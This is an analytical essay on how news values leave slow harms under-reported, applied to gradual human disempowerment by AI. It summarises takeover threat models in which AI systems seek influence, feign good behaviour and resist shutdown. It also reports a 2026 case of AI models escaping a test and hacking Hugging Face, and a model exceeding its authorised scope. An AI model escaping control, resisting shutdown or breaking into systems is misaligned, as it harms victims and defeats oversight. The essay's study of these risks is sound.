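Tobacco became news through the companies' secrets, without the need for pictures or an extreme event. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and 30 years later another study confirming this was not much of a story. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, reporters had copies of internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, in which its lawyer had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive.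 Mississippi sued the industry that May to recover the cost of treating smokers, and other states followed.

The leak turned a familiar health risk into a scandal in Molotch and Lester's sense. The lawsuits then kept it in the news for years, because a court case produces dated events such as a filing, hearings, the release of documents and a verdict or settlement. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. But much of the progress against smoking came before the leak, in decades when the news about it was fairly dull. The share of American adults who smoked had already fallen from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 25 per cent.

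The easiest way to turn a slow harm into a news event is to report that it has passed a round number. On 9 May 2013 the American government's observatory on Mauna Loa, Hawaii, reported that the daily average of carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million for the first time in its records, and newspapers around the world covered it. The 400 mark has no special physical significance. The government soon revised its figure for the day to 399.89, which meant that the daily average had not yet passed 400.

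DeLeo and colleagues had the impression that COVID-19 milestones such as 100,000 cases got more attention than daily counts, but they did not measure this. Milestones are much better at drawing attention to harms that grow quickly, because they come more often. If cases double every week, they go from 100,000 to a million in about 23 days. Carbon dioxide was rising by a little over 2 parts per million a year in 2013, and at that rate it passes a multiple of 100 only about once in 45 years. It passes a multiple of ten every four or five years, but "410" makes a weaker headline than "400".

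Publishing a report or an index on a fixed date solves that problem, because it comes out whatever the number is. In December 2001 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the first results of PISA, a test of 15-year-olds in 31 countries. German pupils scored 484 in reading, against an average of 500. Many Germans had assumed that their schools were among the best in the world, and the "PISA shock" led to years of argument, national standards for schools and more all-day teaching, although the schools had not got worse that week. American pupils scored close to the average, and the same report caused much less fuss in the United States.

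The comparison suggests that a scheduled report gets heavy coverage when it contradicts what people believed. This is a disadvantage for an index of a slow decline, because each edition will probably confirm the previous one. But even an unsurprising edition gives reporters an occasion to return to a harm that never produces accidents, and they would otherwise have none.

### What goes wrong when an event stands in for a process

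Readers may take the event for the whole problem. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, a writer in Common Dreams (2014) argued that people who follow such cases can see the results of structural racism but lose sight of its "everydayness". Similarly, the film from Korem showed starving people on a dry plain but could not show the civil war. According to the famine researcher Alex de Waal, the army's attacks on farms and markets during that war did much to turn a drought into a catastrophe. Food and money helped the people in the camps but did nothing about the war.

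People tend to blame whoever was closest to the event. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, much of the public anger fell on its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, who had been drinking. Federal investigators also blamed Exxon for an overworked and tired crew, and the Coast Guard for poor ship tracking. Officials can also use the suddenness of an event to present a preventable failure as bad luck, so that nobody is blamed, as DeLeo and colleagues describe.

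When a reform addresses a dramatic event, people can also mistake it for a solution to the wider problem. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and produced the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which among other things required new tankers to have double hulls. But in 2002 the US National Research Council estimated that runoff from land, polluted rivers, small boats and aircraft accounted for nearly 85 per cent of the oil that human activity put into North American waters, while spills from tankers and pipelines accounted for less than 8 per cent. The law helped keep the spills' share low, and a large spill in one bay can do more damage than the same oil spread along a coast, but double hulls did not address the sources of most of the oil.

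In a paper for a policy workshop, Birkland (2018) wrote that the idea that events lead to policies that address the "real" problem is appealing but needs careful thought. DeLeo and colleagues write that some laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes, without any assessment of whether those programmes work. They also cite research suggesting that one event is rarely enough to change policy, and that change tends to come after several events have revealed the same fault.

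The last drawback is that people who have the resources to stage events get an unfair advantage. NASA has satellites and a state's attorney general has lawyers, but a town whose residents each suspect their cough has got worse has neither. People who cause harm can stage events too. In January 1954, when evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was starting to alarm smokers, the tobacco companies bought space in more than 400 American newspapers to promise they would investigate.

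### When an incident opens a wider debate

Regina Lawrence, an American political scientist, studied how far an event can drive debate in news about police violence. Bennett's indexing idea implies that critics of the police will appear in the paper mainly when officials are already arguing with one another. Lawrence tested this in *Accidents, Icons, and Indexing* (2001), using the index of the *Los Angeles Times* from 1987 to 1992. She found 1,189 entries about police use of force, 593 of which contained an opinion, and recorded whether each opinion came from an official.

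She concluded that dramatic incidents can lead journalists to include a significant share of challenging views even before officials disagree. But in the two dramatic cases of alleged brutality she compared, the final effect on how the news defined the problem depended on both the features of the incident and conflict among officials. Critics who get into the news because of an incident may therefore need help from people in power to stay there.

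The beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police officers in March 1991 had both. A neighbour filmed it, so reporters did not have to rely on the police for an account. More than 20 officers were at the scene, and some had joked about the beating in messages between patrol cars, so it was hard to blame one man's temper. Then the mayor, Tom Bradley, called on the police chief to resign. A commission examined the whole department and by July had identified 44 officers with six or more complaints of excessive force against them. Reporters could write about training, discipline and race as news because officials were fighting over them.

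Most incidents have none of these features. For *The Politics of Force*, Lawrence studied more than 500 incidents reported in the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Times*, and showed that the police usually get to define what happened. They can say that a suspect was violent or that one officer broke the rules, and either way the story ends within a day or two. She contrasted this institutionally driven news with event-driven news, in which an unexpected incident lets other people define the problem. In an updated edition, Lawrence and Richardson (2022) call such incidents one of the few real opportunities for activists and marginalised people to challenge the powerful.

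The evidence is limited because index entries only briefly summarize articles, Lawrence meant her counts to show only which views were more prominent, and one extraordinary case dominates the end of the period. Still, her conclusion is plausible for other slow harms. A bridge collapse might lead reporters to ask about inspections, but if both parties had voted for the cuts, the debate could still end up focusing on the contractor who last repaired the bridge.

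### Slower kinds of reporting

Galtung and Ruge suggested a remedy for each of their twelve factors, and several of these would directly help slow harms reach the news. They wanted more background and build-up in the news, and journalists better trained to report long-term developments. They also wanted more attention to causes other than individual people, which they thought would need special training, and occasional reports on things too ordinary to count as news. They asked for more follow-up after a gap, because readers often hear that something bad has happened but not what anyone later did about it.

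Galtung and Ruge saw two difficulties with their recommendations. First, correcting the factors one at a time might leave their combined effect in place. In the invented example, ten years of weakening bridge inspections scored four points when a story needed six. An editor who stopped caring about frequency would raise the score only to five. Second, they thought that elite newspapers already did much of what they recommended, but mainly for elite readers. Zaller, who wanted popular news only to sound alarms, was content with that division of labour, but Galtung and Ruge saw it as a problem because it could widen the gap between what the elite and everyone else knew about the world.

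The same objection applies to the weeklies, quarterlies and yearbooks that report some of the trends that dailies miss. Quarterlies in particular have far fewer readers than dailies, and most of those readers probably already know something about the subject.

An experiment by Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White, published in *Science* in 2017, provides stronger evidence that editors can raise a subject without waiting for an event. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects, such as immigration or climate, in weeks that the researchers picked at random. Over the week, the articles increased Twitter posts on the broad subject by about 63 per cent of a normal day's total, or roughly 9 per cent a day, which is a surprisingly large effect for such small outlets. The experiment shows that people respond to coverage that no event prompted,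 but it measured only Twitter posts over a single week, and a slow harm needs attention for years.

Solutions journalism, which reports on how people are responding to a problem and whether the response works, is meant to prevent the discouragement that Downs described. In a 2019 experiment, Karen McIntyre found that people who read about an effective solution felt less negative and liked the article more than people who read about the problem alone. But they were no more likely to act or to say they would. If bad feelings drive readers away from a subject, solutions journalism might keep them reading about it for longer, but an experiment with a single article can't test that.

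Investigative reporting is expensive, but it may be worth the money to society even when it isn't to the newspaper. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James Hamilton examined a series in the Raleigh *News & Observer* about North Carolina's probation service, which had too few officers and had lost track of many offenders. Like the neglected bridge inspections, this was a slow institutional failure, but it still took an event to prompt the series. The reporters began investigating after police charged two men on probation with murdering a university student. The state then reformed the service, and Hamilton estimated that in the first year the public gained $287 for every dollar the newspaper had spent, mainly because fewer people on probation committed murder. However, he chose a successful series, and the estimate depends on the value assigned to a life.

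Investigations can also uncover harm that is missing from records. In 2002 the *Boston Globe* revealed that the Catholic Church had protected priests who sexually abused children. Less than 0.5 per cent of the alleged assaults in the United States over four decades took place that year, but according to Amber Boydstun, 32 per cent of the survivors came forward that year. Before then, comparing news coverage with complaints would have made the problem look fairly small.

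Data reporting avoids some of the problems of relying on one dramatic case, because it counts every case. The *Washington Post* began recording every fatal shooting by an American police officer in 2015 and found nearly 1,000 in the first year, more than twice the FBI's usual figure. The project didn't depend on a video or a quarrel between officials, and it gave later reporters a baseline for comparing the next incident. In 2019 the FBI began collecting its own national data on police use of force, although police departments don't have to take part.

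## Gradual loss of human control, judged as a news story

Premise 5 puts the gradual erosion of human control by AI in the same category as pollution. Pollution can be measured, but nobody has yet seen a society hand most of its decisions to machines, so the premise rests on descriptions of what that might look like. The best-known descriptions differ in how many visible incidents they include along the way, and the number of incidents may affect news coverage as much as the speed of the process does.

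### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control to AI gradually, without a powerful system escaping its makers' control and quickly overpowering everyone, as in the usual account of AI catastrophe. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because all three have always needed human labour and thought. If AI systems did most of that work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and then much of their deliberate influence too.

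Companies make what people want because people have money, which they have mainly because companies need their work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would fall and workers would have less power to strike or boycott. A company that required a human to approve every decision would lose business to faster rivals.

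Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and let them vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to an oil state, which can more easily neglect its citizens. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and automation would weaken that check. In culture, harmful ideas have tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined. Such an idea could last much longer if AI systems wrote it, spread it and read it.

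Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move people's vulnerability from the economy to the state, because they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also spend their money on lobbying and on changing public opinion.

In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable and keep voting while their influence shrinks. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

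In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as reported crime, and that the gap between these measures and what people care about, such as actual crime, will widen. Law enforcement might end up lowering reported crime by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. People would correct such problems until the systems became too complicated for them. Christiano thought there might never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

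Christiano also described a more violent ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while that is useful to them. They would stop once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. This would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. In the paper's example, set in 2040, years of deepfakes, data theft, surveillance and job losses have already weakened many countries when a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Newspapers would report the attack, but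 too late to help prevent the collapse.

### Whether it would happen, and whether people could stop it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic of Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own shares and other capital. Those owners would receive the income from AI, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned for themselves. The critic thought this would concentrate wealth and power in a few hands but wouldn't disempower everyone unless the AI was misaligned, meaning roughly that it didn't do what people wanted. Presidents and heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement.

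The critic guessed that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote a far gloomier estimate from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. The two estimates cover different scenarios, and both are personal judgments.

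In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out public resistance that would slow the process. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the recent union campaign by American screenwriters for rules on AI. The workers AI displaces may also be highly skilled, and so better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

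Jedlička is right that a smooth decline with no revolt would be historically unusual. But he acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that past success in correcting course doesn't guarantee success against AI that is cleverer than people. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but they argue that surveillance and automated policing might stop it before it put any real pressure on the state.

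The critic's most important argument for premise 5 is that a gradual process gives people time. They could understand the problem much better once it was under way, and use AI to help them respond, so it might make sense to leave it for later. Christiano disagreed in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people had delegated their work to an enormous number of AI systems, they would eventually be unable to undo it, because those systems would be doing almost everything in the world and would oppose undoing it. A single country might still try, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the most powerful economies could then be the ones that had given up the most human control.

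Having time helps only if people notice what is happening, and the argument from news values gives reason to doubt that they will. Noticing may not be enough either. Christiano expected many people to have a vague sense that something had gone wrong, and he thought there might be strong but badly aimed populist demands for reform. If he is right, more articles saying that something is wrong would achieve little, but articles explaining which decisions to take back, and from which systems, might help.

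### What these accounts say about the news

None of these works discusses news values or the issue-attention cycle. Their comments on the media mostly concern other dangers. Kulveit and colleagues think people may come to rely on AI for news and analysis. They also note that rich companies can buy media outlets, and that firms with large investments in advanced AI already own most of the biggest social media sites. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, there is so much fabricated material that rational public debate becomes almost impossible.

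Those worries are about news that somebody has bought, filtered or faked. The argument in five premises doesn't depend on any of that, because honest reporters at an independent newspaper could miss the process by looking for events. The two problems could also make each other worse. A reporter covering a slow harm needs records that go back years, and if AI systems keep and summarise those records, a mistake or a deliberate omission would be harder to find.

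### Two stories on one editor's desk

Applying Galtung and Ruge's twelve factors to AI therefore extrapolates from their theory, and the scores below are illustrative judgments. They compare two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breaks into an American company's systems over a weekend and copies its customer records. In the second, American employers, banks and government offices spend ten years letting AI systems decide whom to hire, who gets a loan and who qualifies for benefits. By the end, the people nominally in charge approve almost everything the systems recommend. "0 or 1" marks a factor that could get either score.

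| Factor | AI agent breaks into a company | Ten years of handing over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 (over in a weekend) | 0 (takes a decade) |
| Threshold | 0 or 1 (depends how many records it copies) | 0 (no single year's change is large) |
| Unambiguity | 1 (plainly a break-in) | 0 (managers can call it efficiency) |
| Meaningfulness | 1 (readers are customers of such companies) | 1 (readers apply for jobs and loans) |
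| Consonance | 1 (films have prepared readers for rogue machines) | 0 or 1 (readers expect AI to take jobs, but may not expect people to give up authority willingly) |
| Unexpectedness | 0 or 1 (surprising at first, less so each time) | 0 (each year resembles the last) |
| Continuity | 1 (AI is already in the news) | 0 or 1 (AI is in the news, but this side of it may not be) |
| Composition | 0 (the page needs no balancing) | 0 (the same) |
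| Elite nations | 1 (United States) | 1 (United States) |
| Elite people | 0 or 1 (the head of the AI company may be famous) | 0 (thousands of ordinary managers) |
| Persons | 0 or 1 (software is not a person, but reporters can write about it as if it were) | 0 (nobody made the overall decision) |
| Negativity | 1 (a crime with victims) | 0 or 1 (services may improve while influence shrinks) |
| **Total** | **7 to 11** | **2 to 5** |

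The ranges don't overlap, so the break-in is the more newsworthy story even if the editor settles every doubtful score in favour of the slow process. The table is weaker evidence that the slow process would stay out of the paper. That story would fall short of the six points that the bridge inspections needed, but the six-point threshold was invented. The page leads that Harcup and O'Neill counted in British newspapers had only about three factors each, so a story scoring between two and five is fairly ordinary by that standard.

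Reference to persons is the hardest factor to score. Galtung and Ruge rated accidents with technical causes low on it, and an AI agent is a technical cause. But a reporter can describe an agent, unlike a gas valve, as acting on purpose, for example by writing that it looked for a way in and covered its tracks. An AI incident may therefore seem to have a culprit even when no human meant any harm.

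The slow process has nothing similar. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, describes gradual loss of control as "not caused by a single agent leading to a single defining event". Someone could still name a culprit. Jedlička remarks that when a company lays people off, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was the cause. An employer who announces 5,000 redundancies and attributes them to AI gives reporters a date, a number and a culprit, even if the real cause was poor sales.

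Gradual loss of control may not meet the news value of negativity, because its early years might look like good news. Kulveit and colleagues expect that economic growth could hide the shift in power, and they show a simplified model in which wages rise for a while before collapsing. A benefits office that used AI might answer in a day instead of a month, and a reporter investigating the loss of human control there would find mostly satisfied applicants.

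The critic's objection would also raise the scores. If a few executives and officials are likely to gain power while everyone else loses it, the story has elite people and someone to hold responsible, and those two points would bring the range to between four and seven. Gradual concentration of power is therefore easier to report than a gradual loss of control that leaves nobody in charge.

### Downs's conditions applied to AI

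Downs's first condition is that a minority suffers much more than most people do. This fits the early years, when AI might displace translators and junior programmers while most people enjoy cheaper services. It fits the later years less well, because Kulveit and colleagues fear a worldwide and permanent loss. Even in the early years, the condition applies only to suffering that people can feel. Someone whose vote has less effect than it used to has lost something, but has no particular moment at which to notice it, and so isn't constantly reminded of the problem.

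Downs also required that the suffering come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Here both benefit, because customers get faster service, companies save money, and governments gain an advantage over rival states. Kulveit and colleagues add that some people who have close relationships with AI systems want to reduce the stigma attached to those relationships. When the public realized what reversing the process would require, as in Downs's third stage, a great many people would have something to give up. That would make it easy to lose interest, although skilled workers who had lost their careers might stay interested longer than Downs's bus passengers did.

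His third condition, that the problem is not exciting or no longer is, doesn't fit AI. People are interested in machines that talk, in the fortunes made from them and in predictions that they will kill everyone, so judged by this condition alone, AI should hold the public's attention unusually well.

But interest in AI isn't the same as interest in who makes the decisions. A new chatbot is exciting, but when a county benefits office stops requiring a second official to check the software's refusals, the news seems as dull as a change in bridge-inspection intervals. A newspaper might run 1,000 articles about AI in one year and 3,000 five years later, with only 20 in each of those years about the transfer of decisions. A search for "AI" would show that coverage had tripled, even though the number of articles about the slow process hadn't changed.

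Anyone who uses the amount of AI news to refute or defend premise 5 therefore has to count only the articles that deal with human control. These may include some stories about chatbots or redundancies that don't use those words. If the transfer of decisions has never had much coverage of its own, it is still in Downs's pre-problem stage. In that case, his conditions for fading don't yet apply to it, and premise 2 matters more than premise 4.

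### If nothing visible goes wrong

The argument is strongest for a process that produces no incidents, because coverage should then stay low throughout. Such a process is close to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which growth continues, crime falls and elections take place on time.

Success at preventing accidents could make this more likely. Christiano pointed out that people who are good at fixing small AI failures may never get a medium-sized warning. Each repair is sensible, but together they remove the events that would have prompted reporters to look at the whole arrangement.

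Measurement could still turn a slow change into news. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the complexity of legislation, and AI's share of GDP as distinct from the shares of labour and capital. If labour's share fell from 60 per cent by half a percentage point a year, no single year's fall would look remarkable, but after 20 years the share would reach 50 per cent, and statisticians could announce that on the day they recorded it.

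Other measures would be harder to interpret. Suppose officials at the benefits office reject 20 per cent of the software's recommendations in its first year and 1 per cent in its tenth. The software may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question, and until somebody answers it, a reporter can't tell readers whether the fall in rejections is good news.

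The prediction of silence also leaves out what people learn without the news. On Zucker's theory, coverage matters less for problems that people experience themselves, and someone who has lost a job to AI already knows it. Redundancies also lead to strikes and election campaigns, which reporters cover routinely. For the process to produce no incidents at all, people would probably have to be paid well enough not to protest, or companies would have to replace workers only as they retire. Jedlička would consider that unlikely. His objection is therefore strongest against the version that best fits premise 5.

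### If things go wrong often

Christiano's article describes incidents as well as a slow decline. He imagines an automated company that disappears with the money, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources when people discover its bad behaviour and try to shut it down. One could add less dramatic failures, such as software that mistakenly cancels 10,000 people's benefits.

The prediction of low coverage fails for a process like this, because such incidents are short, clear and bad. Coverage would fall after each one, as premise 4 implies, but the next incident would happen before coverage had fallen very far, so legislators would have repeated opportunities to act.

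Even then, people might not connect the incidents. After the benefits mistake, a reporter might blame the software supplier and the office might switch to another, but officials would be no more able to question the software's decisions than before. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people at first treat a series of security breaches as isolated and only gradually see a pattern. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find. This would also help reporters, because a regulator that compares 40 failures can publish a report on what they have in common.

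Repetition might also make readers numb, or persuade them that AI failures are a normal trade-off for cheap services. Even so, a gradual loss of control with frequent incidents resembles road deaths or police violence more than soil erosion. Premise 5 as stated is wrong about this kind of loss, because it does produce events. People might still fail to correct the problem, but the reason would be how they understood the coverage or who had the power to act on it, rather than a shortage of coverage.

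### If the incidents are about something else

AI might also produce many incidents that have little to do with the transfer of decisions. For example, an AI agent might break into a company, a faked video might disrupt an election, or a chatbot might give a teenager dangerous advice. Each would deserve coverage. Meanwhile, the benefits office and the bank would keep handing over decisions to systems that work as intended.

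On this argument, we should now expect heavy coverage of AI but very little of the gradual loss of human control. If newspapers and parliaments have room for only a few AI stories at a time, as Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of carrying capacity suggests, the break-ins will take up most of that room. This could be worse than no coverage, because people who read about AI every day may reasonably believe that they are keeping track of it.

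The response to the incidents might even speed up the transfer. Suppose the break-in leads to a strict law on testing and security that makes AI agents much more reliable. That would be an achievement, but a bank that had kept human loan officers because it didn't trust the software would then have one less reason to employ them. None of these writers describes this sequence, though it follows from their view that institutions hand over more control as the systems get better.

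Attention can also spread from one problem to a related one, as it did from the Santa Barbara oil spill to the rules on steel casing. A break-in by an AI agent could lead people to ask who gave the agent so much access, why nobody had to approve what it did, and whether the company could still run its systems without it. Those questions are about human control, and a rule requiring a person to approve certain actions might also help in the bank and the benefits office.

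How far attention spreads probably depends on what people think the incident was about. If officials and companies call it a security failure, the follow-up stories will be about passwords and hackers. If somebody calls it a failure of supervision, reporters have a reason to look at other places where supervision has weakened, including those where nothing has gone wrong yet.

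## What the news has reported about AI and human control

If the argument about news values is right, newspapers in 2025 and 2026 should have printed many stories about AI but very few about the gradual handover of decisions to it. Researchers have counted AI stories by tone, type of risk and who gets quoted. But no published study appears to have measured coverage of gradual loss of control separately, so any test of the prediction has to be indirect.

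### Launches, chief executives and extinction

AI news has focused on the industry for years. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets and found that nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A product launch is easy to cover because the company chooses the day, supplies the pictures and offers someone to interview.

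Company events still mattered in 2025. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* summarises an analysis of 12,000 articles by CARMA, which measures media coverage for public relations departments. CARMA rated 57 per cent of the coverage positive, and found that optimism spiked around model launches, conferences and large investments, then faded. Chief executives made up 43 per cent of the top groups of commentators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had 33 per cent of the coverage given to AI leaders, and Elon Musk had 27 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because CARMA sells its services to companies like the ones it was measuring. CARMA also gives no figure for the share of coverage about product launches, so its results can't be compared with the British 60 per cent.

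Academic studies disagree about the tone of AI news. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and her coauthors of 30 studies, most of which found a strong increase in AI news and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *Disappointment or hype?* found a cautious tone in three prominent American dailies, and more interest in everyday uses than in speculation about the future. But articles in those dailies were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

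Ordinary business news may be the coverage most relevant to a slow handover of decisions to AI. An article about an insurer that has started using AI to process claims is about delegation, even if the reporter doesn't think of it that way. *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026) rated 47 per cent of 498 hand-coded articles about AI in Danish companies as positive. The institute wanted the media to give more space to barriers and limitations, and to open a democratic conversation about AI in companies. Some of the handover is therefore reported, but often as good news, as one would expect if the early years of a gradual loss of control look like an improvement.

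AI news mentions extinction less than critics of the coverage sometimes suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the risks mentioned in AI news from 27 countries into six categories, and an article could fall into more than one. Existential threats reached 9 per cent in Europe and the Middle East, the highest figure for any region. In one of the other regions the figure was 6.7 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for societal risks and 32.9 per cent for legal and rights-related ones. Extinction stories are therefore too few to explain why the gradual loss of human control is under-reported.

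### Where loss of control disappears in the counts

Researchers tend to use categories that split up the subject of AI and human control. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to sort the negative effects of AI into the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The coverage emphasized socioeconomic and environmental risks most, and gave less emphasis to risks from human-computer interaction.

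The repository puts people delegating key decisions to AI under human-computer interaction, so the result seems to support the prediction. But the same domain includes people who rely too much on a chatbot. The repository puts the concentration of power under socioeconomic risks, and AI systems that pursue their own goals under system safety. An article about gradual disempowerment could fall into any of these three domains, so adding up their totals would not show how many such articles there were. The sample also leans towards free websites, because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from retrieving more than 17.5 per cent of the articles they had found.

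CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) is the closest thing to a measurement, and it partly contradicts the prediction. It compared 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 with the previous year's. Sanchis reported that concerns about the loss of human oversight dominated coverage of AI's risks in 2025, but that media attention moved in 2026 to what she called more immediate threats, including cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Overall, positive coverage fell from 57 to 47 per cent.

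If Sanchis is right, a subject close to gradual loss of control was the leading AI risk in the news for a year, which would count against the idea that the subject can't get coverage. The subjects that later replaced it produce more events, which fits Hilgartner and Bosk's account of problems competing for limited space. But "loss of human oversight" is a broad label. It could cover the slow process described here, as when a bank's loan officers approve whatever the software recommends, and also cases outside it, such as a drone that picks its own targets or a chatbot that ignores instructions.

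A researcher could produce a more useful count by checking whether each article describes people giving up a decision they used to make, and whether it treats this as a single case or as a change over time. Neither question is difficult, and the researcher could check a sample of articles from every year since 2022.

### The break-in as a news event

On Thursday 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The following Tuesday OpenAI said its models were responsible and had escaped from a test. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* then quoted unnamed people on how fast the attack was. Reporters had a named victim, a clear beginning and a surprise when the attacker turned out to be another AI company's software. The real break-in was probably more newsworthy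 than the invented one in the earlier comparison.

The hacking story also had the expected kind of culprit. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), a copy of an Associated Press article, describes the models as "going rogue" in its headline. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the Associated Press that this description let OpenAI escape part of the blame, since people had decided to turn the safeguards off. Other experts replied that what the models had managed to do without human direction was alarming in itself.

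The article then turned to the debate over whether companies should release their models openly. Hugging Face, which promotes open models, had used a Chinese one to deal with the intrusion. So within a week the break-in had become a story about security, blame and industrial policy. Cools's remark came closest to describing the gradual loss of control, because it concerned how much supervision people had chosen to remove.

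New developments kept the subject in the news for months. On 18 August Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In late September the company said it had paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press linked the decision to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

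A pause in training and a cancelled release are unusual news events because nothing visible happens. The public learned of the pauses because OpenAI disclosed them, and of the cancelled release because journalists found out about it. Much of the news about control therefore depended on what one company chose to reveal, even during a year of dramatic incidents.

Officials responded more quickly than they usually do to slow harms. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in, according to Axios. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed the next day that it was investigating AI companies, though Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI admitted its part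 in the break-in.

All of these measures concern whether AI companies can control their own systems. An auditor who checks OpenAI's safeguards won't find out how many benefits offices have stopped reviewing their software's decisions. The response up to the end of September fits the earlier worry that attention to AI incidents would do nothing about the transfer of decisions to AI. But these were early measures, and legislators often start with a problem that has recently caused embarrassment.

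No one seems to have published a daily count of stories about the break-in, so it isn't possible to say how quickly coverage fell. But the subject was still in the news four and a half months after Hugging Face's announcement. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database compiled from news reports, has entries dated 1 December 2026 on AI-assisted attacks against Canadian government networks and on a British test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network.

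### Trends that waited for a company's figure

While the incidents were making news, companies continued to delegate work to AI. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By April 2026 Google put the share at 75 per cent. The share had risen by an average of nearly three percentage points a month over those 18 months, and there was no single day on which Google's engineers handed over their work.

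Anthropic, another AI company, published a similar measure in September 2026. It said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Reuters reported this on 17 September. The change had taken six months, but it became news on the day Anthropic published the figure.

Like the PISA results, each figure gave journalists a particular date on which to report a slow process, but the companies decided when to publish and what to count. Google announced its first figure on an earnings call, where a high number suggests efficiency. Anthropic published its figure five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to control the pace of AI development, when a similar number seemed more like a warning. Either company could stop publishing if the next figure were inconvenient.

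The definitions matter as much as the dates. Google's figure measures who wrote the code, but a person may still have decided what to build and checked every line. Anthropic's figure comes closer to measuring control, but people supervised the work that Claude led, and the company used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Neither figure measures whether the people involved could still do the work themselves, or how often they overrule the AI.

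Some figures do come out on a schedule that no AI company controls. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share that do rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. A rise of half a point a month is dull and would have surprised nobody. The survey is also a poor measure of delegation, since a firm that uses AI to tidy its emails counts the same as one that lets AI decide whom to hire.

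The most striking figures on delegation to AI come from companies that sell the systems. An official survey could give reporters independent figures for comparison by asking firms which decisions they let software make without a person's approval.

### Databases built from the news

Several organisations keep lists of AI incidents, but they compile most of these lists from news reports. Such a list can't reliably reveal gaps in news coverage, because incidents the news missed are likely to be missing from the list too.

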